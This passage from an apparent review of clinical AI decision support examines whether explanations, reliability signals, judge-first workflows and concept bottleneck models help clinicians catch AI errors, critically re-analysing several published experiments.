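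According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review of AI for heart-rhythm disorders in children, background noise or a slight movement of an electrode can also shift the highlighted part of a heart tracing without changing the diagnosis. A doctor who saw both highlighted tracings would have no way to choose between them.

### Testing the system, as with a drug

If explanations cannot show that advice is right, the alternative is evidence that it usually is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) says people often expect experts to be able to justify a recommendation with a causal model of the subject and principles for acting on it. London argues that medicine itself often fails this standard, as it did with aspirin, because doctors' knowledge is less orderly and explicable than people assume, and that accuracy should therefore come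 first.

Babic and colleagues add that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. These physicians trust a drug because the FDA approved it and other experts continue to examine it. Babic and colleagues would treat medical AI the same way, with well-designed clinical trials at least for higher-risk devices. The trials should measure how a system performs when its intended users work with it. This matters for supervision because such trials count the errors that clinicians fail to catch, which a figure for the AI's own accuracy does not include.

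The comparison with drugs makes AI seem more trustworthy than it is, however. When Babic and colleagues wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A physician who trusts such a device as they would a drug may be relying on tests that nobody has run. Doctors also tend to get more feedback on drugs. A doctor who prescribes a blood pressure tablet can measure the patient's blood pressure a few weeks later and stop the tablet if it isn't working, but a radiologist who accepts an AI's "no cancer" may not find out for a year whether it was right.

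Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and an AI system decides who gets one, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed clear rules fixed in advance. For diagnosis, they prefer to let users change the inputs and see how the output changes. In a later and broader paper, *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that current explanation methods do not reveal a system's actual reasons, so the law should not require them. Existing law is less demanding than this criticism suggests, since neither the EU nor the US requires an explanation of every output.

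### Why a fluent explanation may carry no information

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, the economists Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of the complaint that explanations persuade without informing, and tested it. A case with two possible diagnoses is enough to illustrate the model.

Suppose pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely, and an AI that is right 73% of the time answers "pneumonia". By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability of pneumonia is now:

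> (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Now the AI adds an explanation. Let q, a number between 0 and 1, be how good the explanation seems to the reader, and let λ (lambda) be how easily explanations sway that reader. Khanna and colleagues assume that the reader multiplies the weight of the AI's answer by exp(λq):

> belief in pneumonia = 0.73 × exp(λq) / (0.73 × exp(λq) + 0.27)

If λ is 0, the explanation has no effect and belief stays at 73%. If λq is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7 and belief rises to 88%.

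The extra weight would be justified if explanations this good were 2.7 times as common with correct advice as with incorrect advice. Khanna and colleagues assume that they are equally common. A language model that has settled on the wrong diagnosis does not detect the error, so it writes just as fluently as when it is right. Under this assumption, the quality of the explanation carries no information about correctness, so the right multiplier is 1 and the reader should stay at 73%.

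People may have learned to give weight to fluency by listening to each other. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the same work by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, cites a study of people giving each other financial advice. Explanations helped accurate information spread, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right. A doctor who listens for hesitation in a colleague's voice is therefore using real evidence, but the same habit would mislead the doctor when judging a system that never hesitates.

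### The experiment with medical students

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 prescribing cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case had five possible answers, and students divided 100 percentage points among them according to how likely each seemed. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and divided the points again. Students were paid more the closer their probabilities came to the truth, which gave them a reason to report what they believed. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. Without help, the students were right 61.7% of the time on a separate set of ten questions.

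The experimenters randomly assigned students to four groups. Half the students saw explanations and half did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommended answer, while others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another.

The main result is the average probability that students gave to the correct answer after seeing the advice:

| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
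| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | -4.9 points |

Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by 3.3 points. (The abstract of the earlier draft gives the two changes as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but its results table has the same figures as the newer version, from December 2025.)

The students were very poor at resisting wrong advice even when it came without an explanation. Those whose first answer was correct had initially given it a probability of about 80%, according to the earlier draft. This fell to 35.7% after incorrect advice without an explanation, and to 21.3% after incorrect advice with one. The advice alone therefore lowered the probability roughly three times as much as adding an explanation did. Explanations helped most when students had started with a wrong answer and received correct advice,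 raising the probability they gave to the right answer from 74.6% to 88.4%.

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change of belief:

| AI advice | Implied accuracy without explanation | Implied accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's prominent 88% figure applies only when the advice was right, and most of the excess over 73% was present without explanations. Some of that excess may have been reasonable, because students were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was not a mistake. Explanations added about four points when the advice was right and three when it was wrong. This is consistent with the model, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between 73% and 88%.

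Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students less able to tell good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of belief changes more when the advice was wrong. This evidence is weaker because the students were often right before seeing any advice. Correct advice therefore frequently confirmed what they thought, leaving little for an explanation to change, while wrong advice was more likely to contradict them and so left more.

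The results for probabilities surprised the experimenters, who had expected a display of uncertainty to protect students from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, an explanation cost 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and 3.1 points for those who saw a single answer, and the 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation turns an uncertain signal into a convincing story. But the gap between the two losses is only slightly larger than its own standard error, so it could easily be chance. The underlying levels are also more favourable to probabilities than the changes suggest:

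| Format, when the AI was wrong | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw probabilities gave more weight to the correct answer than those who saw a single answer, with or without an explanation. One likely reason is that the probability display named a second drug, which must sometimes have been correct.

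### Showing explanations only some of the time

Khanna and colleagues conclude that systems should show explanations selectively. They estimate an average gain of 4.4 points from explaining advice only when the AI is confident and 4.7 points from explaining it only to clinicians whose own diagnoses are less accurate, compared with 3.3 points from explaining everything.

These estimates do not support the proposal. The 4.7-point figure appears to be the gain among the less accurate half of the students. The other half would see no explanation and gain nothing, so the average gain over everyone would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining everything. The estimate for the confidence policy has the same problem, because that policy would explain only 52% of cases. Both figures can be checked against a policy with perfect foresight, which would explain only correct advice. By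 the paper's formula, that policy would gain 0.73 × 6.3 = 4.6 points, and no realistic policy should gain more. The dollar values in the abstract are also unreliable. Khanna and colleagues value universal explanation at $1.82 billion a year, but the inputs they list multiply to about $180 billion.

Another weakness of the confidence policy is that GPT-4o's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The model was right in 74.4% of the cases above the confidence threshold and 73.4% overall. Selective display might work better with a system whose confidence tracked its accuracy. But clinicians would soon notice that explanations appeared only with confident advice. The presence of an explanation would then indicate how reliable the advice was, which a hospital could tell them directly.

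### How far the experiment supports the sceptics

Defenders of explanations can fairly point out that the average effect was positive. If explanations continued to add 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtract 4.9 when it was wrong, they would raise the average for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the average gain would be 5.7 points. However, the higher average would hide that clinicians had become worse at catching the AI's errors in the other 5% of cases.

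The participants were also students answering exam questions. Khanna and colleagues expect practising doctors to be swayed more, because they are short of time. It is just as plausible that experienced doctors would be swayed less, because they know more and can recognise a bad reason. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, saliency maps helped radiologists follow correct advice and overrule incorrect advice, so results from students may not carry over to specialists.

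In another trial with students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation or to none. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result gives teachers a reason to be careful about giving beginners AI explanations.

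The most important objection is that explanations may not be equally good when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues assumed that they are and did not measure it. The assumption is plausible for fluency, but an explanation also contains facts that a reader may be able to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reader finds a factual error in 10% of the explanations for correct advice and in 50% of those for incorrect advice. If the AI is right 73% of the time, finding an error lowers the probability that the advice is right to 35%, and finding none raises it to 83%. The reader then has a good reason to override some advice and to follow the rest with more confidence.

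This works only if the explanation tends to be wrong when the advice is wrong and right when the advice is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with chest X-rays, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched the AI's. When the AI was wrong, a factually correct explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI. Checking must also be quick enough to be worth the effort, as the maze experiments showed.

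A student may be able to check only part of one explanation from Khanna and colleagues' experiment. The patient had survived a heart attack, and GPT-4o gave atorvastatin, a statin, a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides, a 30% chance. It correctly described the patient's triglycerides, at 5.9 mmol/L, as far above the recommended limit of 1.7. It then stated that statins take priority in very high-risk patients whose LDL cholesterol is above target. A student can quickly confirm the triglyceride result from the case. But the choice between the drugs depends on the priority rule, and the explanation gives a student who doesn't already know that rule no way to check it.

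## The view that clinicians need reliability information and a different order of work

The student who cannot check GPT-4o's rule about statins could still benefit from knowing how often the system is right on similar cases. Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of information central in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. In their account, clinicians follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice because their trust does not match the system's reliability on the case in front of them.

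Other researchers focus on the order of work. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray may struggle to assess the image with an open mind. Psychologists call this effect of early information on later judgements anchoring. The usual remedy is to require the physician to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

These ideas have led to three designs. A system can display its overall accuracy, such as "correct in 90% of cases". It can attach a signal to each piece of advice, such as a confidence score or the system's record on similar patients. The hospital can also set a rule about whether the clinician or the AI assesses a case first.

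### Why one accuracy figure cannot say when to override

Suppose that only two diagnoses are possible. As before, p is the AI's accuracy and h is the physician's accuracy without it. Assume that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and:

> probability that the AI is right = p(1 - h) / [p(1 - h) + (1 - p)h]

This is more than one half whenever p is greater than h, so the physician should side with whichever of them is usually more accurate. If h is 75% and the physician knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 75% for every disagreement. The physician should then always follow the AI and will never catch its errors.

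If the system adds that it has been right on only 62% of similar films, the formula gives 35%, and the physician should keep their own diagnosis. Catching errors therefore requires a figure that changes from film to film.

In practice h also varies, so a physician who is unusually sure about one film has a reason to override the AI even without a local figure. But most clinicians don't know how often they are right about a particular kind of film, so they have only half of what the formula requires.

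### Five ways of communicating performance

Gurney and colleagues support their view with an experiment that compared five conditions and involved 272 people, who were not clinicians. Telling participants the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did. The experiment matches one reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) in size, design and authors. In that experiment, US adults recruited online guessed whether people in a California dataset earned more than $80,000. Behzad and colleagues chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it requires no expertise.

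Each participant judged 40 people after ten practice cases. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

| What participants saw | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

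Only the groups with a case-specific signal did significantly better than people without AI. The comparison with advice alone is more relevant to a hospital that already has an AI system. The local figure improved on advice alone by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference could be chance. Despite the title of the 2026 paper, confidence scores did at least as well as the local figure.

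Behzad and colleagues also examined when people followed the advice. They selected the AI's eight errors so that the signals were rightly low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The table shows the odds of following the advice relative to the odds for people who saw advice alone, so a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Added information | Advice right | Advice wrong, signal low | Advice wrong, signal high |
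| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure made people somewhat more likely to follow advice in general, although its effect on following wrong advice was not statistically significant. The case-specific signals helped people follow right advice, and helped them reject wrong advice when the signal was low. When the signal was high but the advice was wrong, people were much more likely to follow it than if they had seen no signal.

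In the 2025 results, when the AI was wrong but confident, people with the local figure followed its advice less often than people with confidence scores. The difference was not significant, however, and both groups did worse than people with advice alone. This makes it hard to accept Gurney and colleagues' claim that the local figure was especially valuable in such cases.

Participants with better signals did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure, not explanation. They may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group without exposure. Every group learned after each decision whether it had been correct, feedback that radiologists seldom get so quickly.

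### Computing a record on similar cases

To produce a local figure for the pneumonia film, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past films that the model did not train on and whose final diagnoses are known.
2. Run the model on each film and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a measure of similarity, based for example on the patient's age and oxygen level or on the numbers with which the model represents an image internally.
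4. Find the k past films closest to the new one and divide the number the model got right by k.

If the model was right on 31 of the 50 nearest films, the display would read 62%.

Behzad and colleagues instead trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree's predictions were correct only 66% of the time. People who reached the end of the same branch formed a group, and the display showed how often the AI had been right about that group. An expert can read a tree's branches to see which kinds of case the AI is more likely to get wrong, but Behzad and colleagues did not show the tree to participants because they thought it would overwhelm them.

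Local figures are often uncertain because they are based on few cases. For 31 correct out of 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. For 6 out of 10, it is about 30 points, which makes the figure nearly useless. Using more films reduces the margin but brings in films that are less similar.

One solution is to blend the local record with the overall one. If the AI is right 90% of the time overall, the designer can add 20 imaginary films judged at that rate:

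> (31 + 20 × 0.9) / (50 + 20) = 70%

This works poorly for rare diseases. Suppose the archive has only three similar films and the model was right on one. The blended figure is (1 + 18) / 23, or 83%, which looks reassuring but comes almost entirely from ordinary patients. Without blending, a program set to find 50 neighbours will fill the list with common diseases that look similar. In either case, a message that there are too few similar cases to judge would help the physician more.

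A local figure also goes out of date. The hospital may buy a new scanner or start admitting younger patients, or the developer may update the model. The display will still show a precise percentage based on conditions that no longer hold. Replacing the old films takes time because the hospital must wait for confirmed diagnoses, which come disproportionately from patients who had further tests.

A confidence score doesn't need an archive each time someone uses it, but it must be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effects of misleading confidence. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right about half the time. Participants answered first, then saw the advice labelled high, medium or low confidence.

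Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It rose by only 2 points where the label was misleading. On those puzzles, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly rejected correct advice because it was labelled low-confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated system will produce some misleading labels. Of 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence, about ten will be wrong, and their high-confidence labels will encourage the physician to trust them.

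### A traffic light for language-model advice

The best evidence that reliability signals help doctors comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations. The physicians could consult the recommendations or ignore them. All had training in the use of language models, as did those in an earlier trial of flawed advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

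The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating, with a traffic light, for each recommendation. Qazi and colleagues call these two cues a nudge.

The light was based on the average confidence rating from three language models. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also given the advice. Under the registered plan, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

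Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers for the quality of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

Because the same physicians saw both cues, nobody can tell which one helped. The income experiment suggests that the traffic light produced most of the improvement, but a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may have a stronger effect on doctors than on people guessing incomes. The 7.6-point gain is also an overall figure for all six cases, so physicians may have caught more of the planted errors, made better use of the sound recommendations, or both.

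The trial was a favourable test of the light in two ways. First, researchers planted the errors, and a language model is more likely to spot a planted error than one it would have made itself. Suppose each of the three models misses 30% of errors. If they miss different ones at random, all three will miss the same error only about 3% of the time. That rises to 30% if they all miss the same errors, and the light will then encourage the physician to accept those errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so some overlap is likely.

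Second, half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a red light more informative than it would be in a hospital. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In the trial, 80% of red lights would then mark an error. If only 10% of recommendations were wrong, 31% of red lights would, and physicians who saw about two false alarms for every real one might start to ignore the light.

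### Making the clinician judge first

Much of the interest in judging first goes back to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software to make people think before they accept its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) report in *Who Goes First?* that people in that experiment relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Other forcing designs show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it.

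Those participants were lay people, so Fogliato and colleagues tested the rule on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image, while others recorded their own findings first and could then revise them.

The radiologists who judged first agreed less often with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their first answers, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This is worrying because a disagreement between two independent readers is a good reason to look again. But judging first did not take longer, and the order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

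Whether such a rule improves accuracy depends on the balance between the two effects. With two possible answers, suppose that judging first reduces the share of right advice that clinicians follow by x, and the share of wrong advice by y. Average accuracy then changes by:

> (1 - p)y - px

If an AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises only if y is more than four times x. At 90%, y must be more than nine times x. So as AI systems improve, a rule that makes clinicians more sceptical of all advice becomes harder to justify by its effect on average accuracy, although a hospital may still want it if the errors it prevents are especially harmful.

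Clinicians who judge first can be reluctant to change their answers. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined studies of more than 300 medical professionals who read scans, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. All recorded a diagnosis before seeing advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Accuracy still rose by 3.5 points in the pooled analysis (the abstract gives 2). But no participants saw the advice first, so the studies cannot show that judging first made clinicians keep their answers.

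Cabitza and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was only 28%, but this sounds worse than it is. When the clinician and the AI agree on the right answer, the measure counts the case as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a radiologist who was already certain adds nothing to the score.

### Trials that varied the order

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians worked through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, and then consulted the AI. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

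Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who first worked without it scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The 3-point difference in final scores was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16.

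These results favour having the AI go first, but the AI was good at these cases. It averaged 87% by itself, so an order of work that led physicians to follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial did not report separately how physicians handled the AI's mistakes. When the AI went second, its advice improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

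Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI could anchor on the physician's diagnoses. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use for catching errors, and the obvious fix is to have it analyse the case before it receives them.

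*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), a German study, varied both the order of work and the amount of explanation. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. They either had the AI's suggestions from the start or marked the recording alone and then used the AI as a check. In some conditions the system also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it.

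The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals that a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct. The table shows the F1 score of scorers working with the AI as a percentage of the AI's score when working alone.

| When the AI helped | With explanations and confidence | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 84% | 78% |
| As a later check | 90% | 69% |

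The later check gave the best results with the extra information and the worst without it. Averaged over both information conditions, timing made almost no difference, at 80% for help from the start and 79% for the later check. Each combination of timing and information used a different patient's recording, so some of the variation may come from the patients. Kraft and colleagues report that the later check gave better counts of arousals but took longer, and that most scorers preferred help from the start.

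Even the good result for the later check is doubtful. The correct answers in the table come from the same source as the AI's training data, so scorers could improve just by agreeing more with the AI. When Kraft and colleagues used a consensus of human experts as the standard, the later check brought no overall gain. Scorers found 84% of the arousals, up from 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. Judging first had not made them good at telling the AI's correct suggestions from its false ones. They added many of its suggestions, including false ones, and deleted very few of their own marks.

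Starting with the AI has its own danger, though. One scorer who had suggestions from the start, without explanations, checked only the parts of the recording that the AI had marked, which makes it impossible to find anything the AI has missed.

### When an early suggestion helps

There is also a good argument for giving advice early. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these determine which questions they ask. Advice that arrives at the end may come too late, because the doctor never collected the information that would have supported a different diagnosis.

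Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested this with 297 general practitioners in England and nine simulated patients. Doctors without support were right 63% of the time. A second group, which saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, was right 69% of the time. A third group, which saw a list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis, was right 65% of the time. Only the early list improved accuracy significantly over no support, by about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients.

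Unlike most AI advice, the early list contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so it did not push the doctor towards any one of them. It widened the doctor's thinking at a point when a single answer, such as "pneumonia", would narrow it. The list also always included the correct diagnosis, so the trial did not test what happens when early advice is wrong.

A system could therefore show the possible diagnoses at the beginning, while the physician is still deciding what to ask and examine, and show its own choice only after the physician has recorded a diagnosis. None of these trials tested that sequence. It would probably help more in a consultation, where the physician has to gather the evidence, than with a chest X-ray, where most of the evidence is already on the screen.

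## The view that explanations should be built from clinical concepts

A low reliability score can prompt a physician to look again at a chest X-ray, but the physician can't tell from the score what to look for. Some researchers think explanations could guide that second look if they used clinical concepts. In their view, heatmaps and lists of variable weights fail because they describe the model's inputs, while clinicians reason about findings they can check, such as a pleural effusion.

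Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe explanation as translating a neural network's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into the concepts people think in, such as "striped". They also tested how well people manage without this translation. They trained networks to recognise photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras that had captions written on them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers who tried to work this out from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. A method that scored concepts instead of pixels closely matched the results of removing the captions.

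### Choosing the findings

A designer starts by listing the findings the explanation may mention. This is easiest in a specialty that already diagnoses by checklist. Dermatologists can use the seven-point checklist when they examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying instrument. According to *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers*, the checklist gives 2 points each for an atypical network of pigment, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. It gives 1 point each for irregular dots, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. A total of 3 or more traditionally suggests melanoma. Doctors still use these criteria for deceptive cases. *Seborrheic Keratosis‐Like Melanoma* applied them to 60 melanomas that doctors had suspected were harmless growths.

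Where no checklist exists, designers can draw on standard vocabularies. RadLex, from the Radiological Society of North America, covers radiology. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, arranges more than 350,000 concepts in a hierarchy, so software can match the different words two hospitals use for the same finding. Either vocabulary is too large to use whole in an explanation, so the designer has to choose a short list. For the pneumonia film, it might include consolidation, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. Fever would help separate pneumonia from heart failure, but a model given only the film cannot detect it.

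Some patterns that predict disease have no name, and a system restricted to existing terms cannot use them. A system can instead show an example image of the pattern, as one tested with sonographers does. Designers can also have an algorithm search for recurring patterns and then ask experts to name them.

### Labelling the images

The model then needs examples of each finding. *Translating theory into practice*, a study of privacy in concept-based explanations, notes that these methods usually need large datasets with expert labels, which rules out many public collections. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) uses three collections of skin images because they came with such labels. One of them, Derm7pt, has just over 2,000 images.

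Labelling findings takes a lot of time. Labelling ten on each of 36,369 knee X-rays, the number in one well-known dataset, takes 363,690 judgements, or about 500 hours at five seconds each. The best reply to this objection is that a model taught with findings may need fewer images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that such a model needed only about a quarter of the knee data to match a conventional model trained on all of it. They found no comparable reduction when the task was identifying birds.

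Image-text models offer a cheaper source of labels. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes MONET, which was trained on 105,550 pairs of skin images and text from PubMed and textbooks. Training moves the numbers that represent an image closer to those that represent its caption. A developer can then enter "blue-whitish veil" and rank unlabelled images by how closely they match the phrase. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that dermatologists verified MONET's labels and that MONET outperformed models trained on expert-labelled images. *DermoGPT* (2026) gets labels more directly, by prompting a vision-language model to choose one for each of the seven criteria. However, captions are uneven as training data because caption writers tend to mention an image's striking features and seldom list what is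 absent.

Experts also disagree about findings. Koh and colleagues note that most of the labels on the knee X-rays came from a single radiologist. If the labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect model will appear only 90% accurate. Averaging several experts' labels helps, and the average can preserve their disagreement. If two of three dermatologists see a veil, the training label becomes 0.67, and the model learns to give intermediate scores to lesions on which experts disagree. A finding that experts rarely agree on is a poor choice for an explanation, because the clinician who checks it may be no more reliable than the model.

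### Concept bottleneck models

With labels available, the developer can build a model that has to use the findings. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the findings from the image and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions. If x is the image, g predicts the findings and f turns them into a diagnosis, then the output is f(g(x)). In the most common version, the developer trains both parts together to minimise:

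> total loss = sum over images of [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × sum over findings of L_C(g_j(x), c_j) ]

Here y is the true diagnosis and c_j is the expert's label for finding j. L_Y is the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, and L_C is the penalty for a wrong finding. A typical penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives a veil a probability of 0.85, the penalty is 0.16 when the veil is present and 1.90 when it is absent. λ sets how much weight the findings get. When it is close to zero, the model's findings need not match the expert's labels, and the model becomes an ordinary black box.

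The developer can also train the two parts separately, so that f learns from the experts' labels rather than g's predictions. Koh and colleagues call this independent training.

Suppose a model of this kind examines a mole. To keep the arithmetic simple, f uses the checklist's own points, although a real model would learn its weights from data. It multiplies each finding's score by its points, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

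> probability of melanoma = 1 / (1 + exp(2.5 - total))

The dermatologist looks at the mole and realises that the "veil" is ink from a marker pen. They set that finding to zero, and the model recalculates.

| Finding | Points | Model's score | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atypical network | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
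| Irregular dots | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Regression | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Probability of melanoma | | 62% | 23% |

A heatmap could have shown the dermatologist that the model was responding to the ink, but not that it had misclassified the ink as a veil, or how much the diagnosis depended on this error. But the correction helps only if the dermatologist is right. If the veil was real, removing it could make the model miss a melanoma. The new figure of 23% is also not an independent second opinion, because it partly reflects the dermatologist's own judgment.

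Koh and colleagues tested corrections on the knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections by replacing the model's findings with the labels in the dataset, so the experiment shows what happens when every correction is right.

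### The price in accuracy

A model that predicts only from a short list of findings may lose information. Koh and colleagues found no loss on the knee X-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 for the jointly trained bottleneck model and 0.441 for a standard model. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard model 17.5%. The bottleneck model's error rose to 24.0% with independent training.

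The knee result is probably close to the best case, because radiologists use those same findings to assign the grade. A melanoma diagnosis comes from a biopsy, and no checklist of surface features fully determines what the pathologist will see.

A small loss of model accuracy may be worth accepting if clinicians catch more of the remaining errors. For illustration, suppose a task has two possible answers and clinicians follow 95% of correct advice from either model. If a black box is right 92% of the time and clinicians follow 70% of its wrong advice, their final accuracy is 89.8%. If a concept model is right only 90% of the time, they must follow no more than 57% of its wrong advice to reach the same final accuracy. Clinicians must therefore catch a considerably larger share of the model's errors to make up for a two-point loss, and experiments with people are needed to test whether concepts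 help them do so.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

Even a bottleneck model can use information that its list of findings doesn't show, which researchers call leakage. In the melanoma example, scores of 0.85 and 0.95 both mean "veil present" to a dermatologist, but f receives the exact number. During joint training, the model can reduce its loss by raising the veil score slightly whenever a lesion looks malignant for some reason outside the checklist. This improves the diagnosis and hardly changes the model's accuracy at detecting veils.

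Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage from the diagnosis occurs when:

> I(predicted finding; diagnosis) > I(true finding; diagnosis)

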